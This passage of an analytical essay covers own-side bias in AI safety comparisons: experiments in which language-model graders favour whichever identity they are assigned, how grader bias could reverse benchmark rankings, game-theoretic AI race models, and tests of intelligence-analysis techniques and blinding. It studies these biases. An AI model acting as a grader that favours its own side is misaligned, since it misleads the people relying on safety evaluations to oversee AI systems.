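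Earlier researchers had found that models rate their own writing more highly than other models' writing. That isn't necessarily bias, because a model might write better than its rivals, or might write in a style that it also rates highly. Some studies found that models favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after accounting for quality. But a model could still be favouring what is familiar.

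Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) avoided this problem in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight widely used models. In the simplest, they gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war". The model had to write one of the names beside each word. A model with no preference would favour its own name about 50% of the time.

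GPT-4o strongly favoured itself on ChatGPT's public website, but the preference vanished when the researchers used the same model through the API, the interface for software developers. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions identified the model as ChatGPT, and that it couldn't identify itself without them. When they asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered "Claude 2.0".

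They then added one line to the instructions, telling the model either that it was ChatGPT or that it was the rival.

| GPT-4o's situation | Favoured GPT over Gemini | Favoured GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Developers' connection, no identity given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Told that it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference followed whichever identity the researchers assigned. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, but it had almost no preference between the two when told it was ChatGPT. The researchers found similar results for models from four more families, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. The preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 97.9% of the time when told it was ChatGPT and 10.0% of the time when told it was Gemini.

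### Why a false identity isolates the cause

Lehr and colleagues also asked AI graders to rate practical choices, because word lists don't show that a model would give biased advice. In one experiment, they posed as a hospital considering a medical chatbot and asked the grader how safe the chatbot was. In the description, they changed only which company's model powered the chatbot and which powered a competing product. They also varied what they told the grader about its own identity.

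This is a swap test of own-side bias in judging safety, with AI models in place of people. It also addresses the objection that the judge may know something relevant. GPT-4o might rate a GPT chatbot as safer because of accurate information in its training data, but that information is the same whether the researchers tell GPT-4o that it is ChatGPT or Gemini, so it can't explain a difference in ratings between the two.

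Let *q* be the advantage that the grader would give GPT for any reason unrelated to its own identity, and *s* its self-preference. Then:

GPT's advantage when the grader is told it is ChatGPT = *q* + *s*

GPT's advantage when the grader is told it is Gemini = *q* − *s*

Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result leaves *s*. This assumes that self-preference is equally strong under a true identity and a false one. Applying it to the published safety ratings, which used a seven-point scale, gives the following:

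| Grader | Chatbots compared | Own model's advantage, true identity | Own model's advantage, rival's identity | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT and Gemini | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | GPT and Claude | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and GPT | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and Claude | −0.14 | −0.38 | 0.12 |

In the last comparison, Gemini rated the Claude chatbot as safer whatever the researchers told it about its own identity. The ratings it gave under its true identity would, on their own, make it seem modest. It was still favouring itself, but its higher ratings of Claude hid the bias. People who rate a rival's system as safer than their own could have the same hidden bias towards their own side.

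In the other two experiments, models rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and security software that ran on one model or another. Across all three experiments, the option that matched the assigned identity got a significantly higher rating in 20 of 24 tests, including six of the eight on the medical chatbot. The differences were small in points, but the models used only a narrow part of the scale. The researchers estimated that the ratings favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time.

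The model may merely have been playing the part of a proud Google employee. The researchers tried to rule this out by also telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased", and the figure fell only to 64.9%. They also invented a model called Kingo, and models told they were Kingo favoured it too. Neither result fully rules out role-playing, since a model could play a proud employee who claims to be neutral. But it makes little difference to anyone relying on the ratings whether the cause is role-playing or something deeper.

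GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models, and the practical tests compared only American products. These results are direct evidence of self-preference in AI graders, but they don't show how strongly an American or Chinese official would favour her own side.

### A test that found no self-preference

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) looked for the same bias in newer models and didn't find it overall. Malacaria and Zhang had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each write plans for defending computer networks against attack. The same four models then graded the plans from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6), first without the models' names and then with the wrong names. The researchers labeled ChatGPT's plan as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, Gemini's as Grok's, and Grok's as ChatGPT's.

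Each grader therefore saw one plan with its own name on it that another model had written. If it preferred its own name, that plan should have scored higher than it had anonymously. Over 27 comparisons for each grader, the average changes were:

| Grader | Change when the plan carried its name |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.33 |
| Claude | +0.11 |
| Gemini | −0.26 |
| Grok | −0.19 |
| All four | 0.0 |

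The overall average of zero doesn't rule out bias in a single grader, because ChatGPT's rise and Gemini's fall cancel out. The 0.33 would matter to a tester who used only ChatGPT as a grader. Unlike Lehr and colleagues, Malacaria and Zhang didn't tell the graders who they were, and a model that can't identify itself can't favour its own name. The graders also had a detailed plan to examine, which may have made the name matter less.

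Other labels had a much larger effect. When the researchers called a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. Calling the best plan "poor" lowered its score by 0.44. In another version, the researchers asked for numerical scores and didn't tell the graders to focus on reducing risk. The poor plan with the flattering label then beat the best plan 71% of the time.

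In tests of rival nations' models, an AI grader that is easily swayed by the word "optimal" might also be swayed by "adversary", the word CAISI's mission page uses for foreign systems. The experiment doesn't show this, but CAISI could easily check by having its graders mark the same answers with and without the word.

### When the label is a nationality

A grader can also be biased about nationality without favouring its own. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The researchers changed only each statement's supposed author, who was either another AI model or a person of a stated nationality.

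When the statements had no named author, the models largely agreed with one another. When the researchers attributed the statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less, especially DeepSeek's. A bias towards a model's own country would not explain DeepSeek's result. The models may instead have learned a bias against Chinese sources from their training data.

The statements weren't about AI safety, so this is only indirect evidence about safety tests. But it means that adding a Chinese model to a panel of American graders might not balance the panel. If every grader marks down Chinese sources, their shared prejudice would look like independent confirmation.

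### How far a biased grader could change a result

Some testers already use several graders. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to grade how seven models responded to 500 prompts involving risks to children. The seven models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. One of the graders, GPT-5.4, was also among the models tested, while China's Kimi K2 had no grader from its own company. Using three graders limits how much any one of them can favor models from its own family, but all three came from American companies.

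People can check the AI graders' work, but they don't always agree either. When a second parent re-marked 30 of the CAREBench prompts, the two parents' verdicts matched 78% of the time. That much human disagreement would make a small bias in an AI grader very hard to spot.

Even a fairly small bias could reverse the ranking of two similar models. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and its rival to 9%. If the grader marks a fifth of the first model's harmful answers as harmless but none of the rival's, the published scores will be 8% and 9%, and the more dangerous model will look safer.

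Grader bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek and the American models in 2025. If the American models had responded to 94% of malicious requests, as DeepSeek's did, a grader would have had to excuse more than nine in ten of those responses to bring the figure down to 8%. None of the experiments on self-preference found nearly that large a bias in judging safety.

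## What the bias does in a race

A biased comparison of two AI systems does the most damage when a government or company uses it to decide how fast to develop AI. Nobody has measured own-side bias in an AI race, real or experimental, but researchers have built mathematical models of races that can show what would happen if people acted on a mistaken belief about a rival.

### Trading safety for speed

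In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score deploys its AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

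| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| A rival's AI works | 1 − *e* |
| Anyone's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is how much worse a team thinks a rival's win would be than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity makes the race dangerous even for a team that is ahead. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That is worth doing if the runner-up prefers its own riskier AI to the leader's safer one:

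*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > Δ / *e*

To stay in front, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the highest safety level it can choose is 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the highest level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

The overall risk also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. Suppose µ is 1, so that the widest possible gap in capability is worth as much as abandoning every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

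| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

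Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking risks would help. Armstrong and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive. But it concerns information about capability, and the teams in the model never misjudge how safe anyone's AI is.

### A rule for when to rush

The runner-up's choice suggests a simple rule for two sides whose risks differ. Suppose a side can either rush and deploy first, or hold back and let its rival deploy. By its own values, it does better to rush if:

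1 − own disaster risk > (1 − *e*) × (1 − rival disaster risk)

Own-side bias can enter this rule in two places. Exaggerating the risk that a rival will use its AI for hostile purposes raises *e*, because it makes even a working rival system look bad. Misjudging the risk of losing control of a system changes the disaster risks used in the rule.

Suppose a side's enmity is 0.2, and the true risk of disaster is 30% if it rushes and 10% if its rival deploys. Rushing is worth 0.70 and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the side should hold back. But if its officials judge both risks to be 20%, rushing seems to be worth 0.80 and holding back only 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, so they rush.

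Officials who put the risk at 20% for both systems have 20 points of own-side bias, even though they may look fair, because on the evidence their own rushed system is 20 points riskier than the rival's. By their own values, the mistake makes the result only slightly worse, 0.70 instead of 0.72, but it triples the chance of disaster for everyone else.

Because the two options are close in this example, a much smaller error would also change the decision. The officials would rush if they estimated their own risk at below 28%, the rival's at above 12.5%, or enmity at above about 0.22. If their true risk were 60%, they would have to underestimate it by more than 32 points to rush.

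The rule compares the rival's system with the side's own *rushed* system. Suppose a country's labs would produce a system with a 5% risk if they took their time and a 30% risk if they rushed, while the rival's system would have a 10% risk. The country's officials could truthfully say that their labs are safer than the rival's and still be wrong to rush.

### When both sides make the error

Suppose both sides face the same risks: 30% if they rush and 10% if they let a careful rival deploy. Neither wants to rush if both judge these risks correctly, but if both make the error above, both rush, and the chance of disaster is 30% whoever wins. If they are equally likely to win, each side's expected value is 0.63, compared with 0.81 if both had been careful.

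The error also produces evidence that seems to confirm it. Each side thought the rival's system had a 20% risk when the true figure was 10%. Once the rival is rushing, the true risk rises to 30%, which makes the original estimate look too low.

One biased side is enough to make both sides rush. An unbiased side that sees its rival rushing will rush too, because it gets 0.70 for rushing and only 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 for holding back. An observer who arrived then would see two reckless competitors and couldn't tell which had misjudged the other.

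Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however terrible, might not make both sides stop. In his model a disaster does the same damage, *D*, to both countries, whichever of them causes it. If their systems are equally safe and one country will deploy anyway, each faces the same expected damage whether it deploys first or second, so the size of *D* does not affect its decision.

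If a country believes its own system is safer, *D* comes back into the decision as a reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium":

saviour premium = *D* × (believed chance that own AI is safe − believed chance that rival's AI is safe)

Suppose that deploying costs 10, a disaster costs 100, and a country thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it gives the rival's AI the same chance, it will deploy once its own is worth 12.5. If it gives the rival's AI a 75% chance, it will deploy at 6.25. At 70%, it will deploy even an AI worth nothing, to stop the rival from going first. If it sees this gap because of own-side bias, the officials who most fear a disaster will be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

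Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If they think losing control would be bad enough, pausing is in each country's own interest. If they think it would be less bad, either both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races, or each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The worked example with two identical sides falls into the last category.

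The two models reach different conclusions mainly because Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival won't stop, while Roussel and colleagues let both countries choose. Two of that paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. But own-side bias could undo much of that effect, because people who fear only the other country's AI have little reason to pause their own.

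### Misjudging how far ahead the rival is

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two states and add luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more.

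Their results on information are less pessimistic than the original ones. Openness about capabilities is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. When states know each other's capabilities, one that is far behind may give up, but two that are close may cut safety drastically. This complicates an obvious remedy for own-side bias. If the United States and China shared test results to correct their views of each other's safety, they might also discover that they were nearly level, which could lead both to cut safety.

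Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of what secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the Americans built faster, and by 1961 they had ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviets. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

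Both are errors about a rival's strength. They resemble own-side bias but aren't examples of it, because the Americans weren't comparing how likely each side's weapons were to cause an accident.

Hostility matters most when the lagging country is also capable. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is capable, it cuts corners to get ahead. China's labs are a few months behind America's, so China exaggerating American hostility could be at least as dangerous as America exaggerating China's.

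Removing the bias wouldn't necessarily end a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the competitors are companies that race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### How people behave in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies online. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

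From the second round on, the 340 people who finished chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would be. A player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

The rival's last choice was a better predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

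The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly negative. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment.

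The experiment didn't measure how dangerous people thought their rivals were. The instructions stated the risk, which was the same for both players. Afterwards the researchers asked players whether they had expected the competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the dataset the researchers plan to release leaves out the written answers. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so a player had no reason to fear a rival's unsafe technology, the fear that own-side bias would exaggerate.

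The results do suggest how the bias might spread. If people answer corner-cutting with corner-cutting, an official who mistakes a rival's ordinary work for recklessness could set off corner-cutting too. A better test would make the disaster hit both players, show them safety results for both companies, and ask them to estimate both risks before each choice. Changing only the rival's nationality would then make it a swap test.

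Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with AI models as the players, in races of two to five. Some prompts described a player as believing that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and others as believing that firms do better only at each other's expense. This is close to varying enmity. The link between a player's position and its Unsafe choices changed with both the model and the description, and adding players didn't steadily increase Unsafe play. Models that recalled the rules well could still be bad at tracking the game or calculating the payoffs, so the results are poor evidence of how governments would behave.

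### When the rival really is more dangerous

Correcting a supposed bias can also lead to the worse choice. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20% if a country rushes and 40% if its rival deploys. Enmity is again 0.2, and rushing also loses the country 0.2 in money and goodwill. Rushing is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, so the country should rush. An adviser then persuades its officials that the 20-point gap is own-side bias, and they rate both risks at 20%. Holding back now seems to be worth 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, so they hold back and face a 40% chance of disaster instead of 20%.

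A rival could be more dangerous for ordinary reasons, such as weaker safeguards or less concern about casualties. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less than democracies about avoiding a disaster, since democracies tend to try harder to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy racing against an autocracy also becomes less safe, because it responds to its rival cutting corners. Their suggestion is a reasonable guess about governments, but they don't test it on AI labs.

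The case for rushing also depends on the rival being about to deploy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although others dispute this. If China is not yet racing, an American rush would replace a distant risk with an immediate one, and might persuade China to start.

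Officials therefore have to find out how much the two sides' risks really differ, because subtracting a fixed number of points from every estimate of a rival's risk won't correct for own-side bias. They are best placed to check how much risk their own labs pose when in a hurry.

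## Whether structured techniques and blinding reduce the bias

Intelligence agencies already try to make judgements about rivals fairer by training analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA. In most experiments, ACH has not made people more accurate. But those experiments are only indirect evidence about own-side bias, because the researchers measured other errors and never varied whose side the evidence was about.

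### How ACH works

Suppose an American analyst wants to know whether a Chinese lab is hiding a serious safety failure or has had none. ACH has eight steps:

1. She lists the hypotheses. A careful list would include a failure that the lab hasn't noticed, but two hypotheses are enough to show the method.
2. She lists the relevant evidence.
3. She draws a matrix and scores each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
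4. She removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. She adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
6. She checks whether the result would change if she had misread an important piece of evidence.
7. She reports her conclusion and how likely the alternatives are.
8. She lists future events that would support or undermine it.

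Her matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Hiding a failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has published no incident report | +2 | +2 |
| It won't show outside testers its logs | +2 | +1 |
| Its head of safety resigned suddenly | +1 | −2 |
| Outside testers found no serious fault | −1 | +2 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−1** | **−2** |

The missing incident report fits both hypotheses equally well, so she removes it at step 4. Such evidence is common in intelligence work. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives the example of a country that might recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert either because it plans to attack or because it hopes to prevent a war.

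The totals favour a cover-up, but at step 6 she sees that this result depends entirely on the resignation. If the head of safety left because of illness, "no failure" has a total of zero and becomes the more likely hypothesis. Writing the scores down has helped her see what to investigate next.

### Where ACH departs from Bayes' theorem

To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst has to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis:

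| Evidence | Chance if hiding a failure | Chance if no failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident report | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Won't show its logs | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Sudden resignation | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Testers found no serious fault | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

If the pieces of evidence are independent, she multiplies the ratios together:

odds of a cover-up = starting odds × 1 × 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 = starting odds × 2.25

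Suppose she thinks that about one in ten comparable labs is hiding a failure like this. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence then raises the probability of a cover-up from 10% to 20%, so a cover-up is still unlikely, even though ACH pointed to one. If she had started from 50%, she would have ended at 69% and agreed with ACH.

The National Research Council objects that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Leaving out starting beliefs could reduce own-side bias by removing an unfounded suspicion of Chinese labs, much as Stanovich recommends when a belief is a conviction. But it would also discard sound knowledge, such as a lab's record of false safety reports.

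ACH also discards evidence that fits both hypotheses but fits one better. The lab's refusal to show its logs scores positive on both, so it adds nothing to either total, although it should raise the odds of a cover-up by half. Ten independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds by nearly 58 but leave the ACH totals unchanged.

None of the eight steps involves comparing one country's lab with another's, so an analyst could score the same evidence differently for each lab, and each matrix would still look reasonable on its own. For example, the analyst might score a sudden resignation −2 against the hypothesis that a Chinese lab is innocent, but 0 against the same hypothesis about an American lab, on the grounds that people change jobs.

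### What happened when researchers tested it

Most tests of ACH concern confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company to judge three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Half of them had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

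Participants tended to give new evidence more weight when it supported the explanation they already preferred. Among those with no intelligence experience, the correlation between confidence in an explanation and ratings of the next round's evidence for it was 0.77 without Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and 0.19 with it. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So ACH seemed to help only the non-analysts. But each of the four groups had only five or seven people, and the participants without ACH scored the evidence at the end instead of as they read it.

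Dhami, Belton and Mandel ran the best test on working analysts, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a half-day session and use it, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues, such as whether the man was employed and which languages he spoke. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a 46% probability and the second most likely had 31%.

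| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how informative the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals are smaller where some analysts hadn't written down enough for the researchers to check.

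ACH made analysts pay more attention to which clues were informative but did not make them more likely to find the right answer. They also mostly ignored the population shares, as the method's critics would expect. Only five of the 25 followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted the evidence for it, which is arguably better. The British military's manual departs from ACH in a similar way. According to Dhami and colleagues, its method is to score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up all the scores.

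One objection to this experiment is that real evidence never comes as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence. Participants used a background check and tips from two informants of varying reliability to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each participant judged six cases. Half of the participants used ACH, and the rest used no set technique.

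The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers measured coherence, meaning whether people's judgements fitted together logically. They built the cases in pairs, with evidence of equal strength pointing in opposite directions. A consistent person would give "gang member" in one case the same probability as "street artist" in the other. The answers were off by 22 percentage points on average with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 18 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. ACH didn't improve any of the other measures of coherence either.

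People using ACH also gave too much weight to worthless tips. A tip they considered no better than a coin toss still influenced them about 30% as much as a completely reliable one. At that rate, three worthless rumours about a rival's lab could nearly cancel out one solid report. The researchers didn't measure this in the other group, so ACH may not be the cause.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In another experiment they describe, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, so they counted the same evidence twice.

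The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In a 2024 experiment, researchers showed 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in different formats. Most people chose the answer that comes from counting only supporting evidence when each hypothesis had a column, as in ACH, but most did not when each had a row. The researchers also tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had not trained in ACH. About two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. If other analysts are similar, most of them don't have the form of bias that ACH is meant to correct.

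None of these experiments measured own-side bias, and an analyst who avoids confirmation bias in a case about a battleship can still judge Chinese labs unfairly. Cheikes and colleagues, Whitesmith, and the 2024 researchers studied confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues studied several forms of confirmation bias, along with consistency and accuracy, and Karvetski and Mandel studied coherence.

Two of the experiments would be easy to adapt. In the tribal task, two of the tribes were hostile and two were friendly. Swapping those labels for half of the analysts would have shown whether analysts read the same clues differently. The paired graffiti cases are even closer to a swap test. Replacing "gang member" and "street artist" with "the American lab is at fault" and "the Chinese lab is at fault" would show whether people need less evidence to blame the rival.

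### Correcting and averaging the answers

Agencies can also improve judgements after analysts have made them. The 50 British analysts gave each of the four tribes a probability, and these should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

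The researchers then changed each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers subtracted five points from each. Across both groups, this correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% less than the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just two or three analysts' answers.

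Some of this improvement came from extreme guesses cancelling out, which happens even when the guessers know nothing. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, which it didn't do for random answers.

Neither adjusting probabilities to add up to 100% nor averaging a group's estimates is likely to remove own-side bias. An official who gives a rival's system a 20% chance of causing serious harm and an 80% chance of not doing so may still be biased, but the figures already add up to 100%, so there is nothing to adjust. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares, so the group would need people from both countries. Suppose American analysts rate a Chinese lab's risk 8 points above an American lab's, and Chinese analysts rate it 8 points below. Averaging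 the estimates of equal numbers of each brings the gap to zero, but that is correct only if the two labs are equally risky.

### The case for making reasoning visible

US agencies have promoted structured techniques heavily since their mistakes about Iraqi weapons, but they have done little to find out whether the techniques work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND, looked at how agencies used them in practice. They read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014:

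| Papers | Number read | Number that openly used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix |
| Other CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. This is only modest evidence for the techniques, because the reviewers didn't check whether any forecast came true, and the analysts who used a technique may have had more time or a more suitable subject. It provides almost no evidence about ACH, since the papers mostly used alternative scenarios and none openly relied on it. Some analysts may have used ACH in their research without mentioning it.

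Defenders of structured techniques argue that the techniques have benefits that matter more than accuracy in a laboratory. Heuer and Pherson write, in a handbook excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), that the techniques make an analyst's thinking "more open and available for review and critique". Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, similarly argues that they are valuable to a commander because they show what is known, what is uncertain and where the analyst's confidence comes from. Artner and colleagues add that Cheikes and colleagues tested people working alone, whereas agencies also use the techniques to help groups work together.

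Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems should be harder for ACH than their task, in which analysts had every hypothesis and all the evidence they needed. That is a good answer to the claim that ACH would do better outside the laboratory, but it doesn't refute the argument about review, because a technique could make mistakes easier for a colleague to find without making the analyst more accurate.

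The results on consistency are a bigger problem for the defenders. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A supervisor reviewing one of those matrices would have been checking reasoning the analyst hadn't followed, though she could at least have seen the mismatch and asked about it. But the 25 analysts without ACH were more consistent, and 20 of them had drawn up a table or list without being told to.

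Review might still be the best use of ACH against own-side bias. An agency could require analysts to fill in the same matrix for an American lab and a Chinese one. If a sudden resignation counted heavily against one lab and not at all against the other, a reviewer could point to that row and ask why. Researchers could test this by planting double standards in pairs of matrices and counting how many the reviewers found. Until someone does, the benefit is an assumption. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify a similar assumption behind the US government's standards for analysis, that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements.

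### Considering the opposite

An instruction can reduce a bias that is closer to own-side bias. In earlier research on views about the death penalty, people had rated the same research methods more highly when the results suited them. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston returned to the subject and told some participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Dhami and colleagues report that this made people less inclined to discount evidence against their view. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help, probably because they thought they were already being fair.

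That experiment measured myside bias about a political opinion. An analyst could adapt the instruction by asking, "Would I believe this safety report if an American lab had published it?" But her question changes who produced the evidence rather than what it showed, so the experiment's result may not apply to it. She might also answer yes honestly and be wrong, because people seldom recognise such biases in themselves.

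She might also answer yes for a good reason, such as being able to inspect the American lab, so the question is most useful if she has to write down both scores and explain the difference. Having a colleague score the American version without seeing the Chinese one would be better still, because nobody would have to guess how they would have reacted.

Dhami and colleagues mention two other promising methods. One is to state, when asking for the probability of an event, both that it might happen and that it might not. This made people's answers more accurate and coherent in a 2007 experiment by Williams and Mandel. The other is a video game that measures players' confirmation bias, explains it and gives them feedback. When Morewedge and colleagues tested the game in 2015, a single session reduced the bias for at least two months. Neither experiment tested how people judge a rival.

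### Hiding whose system it is

People can't favour their own side's system if they don't know which one it is. Some of the best evidence that hiding a source changes judgements comes from academic publishing. In 2017 Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had four reviewers assess each paper submitted to a computer science conference, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and technology companies.

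This experiment measured the effect of prestige, not own-side bias. The reviewers who saw the names weren't necessarily wrong, since a good reputation is some evidence of good work. Blinding removes the influence of the source whether or not that influence is justified.

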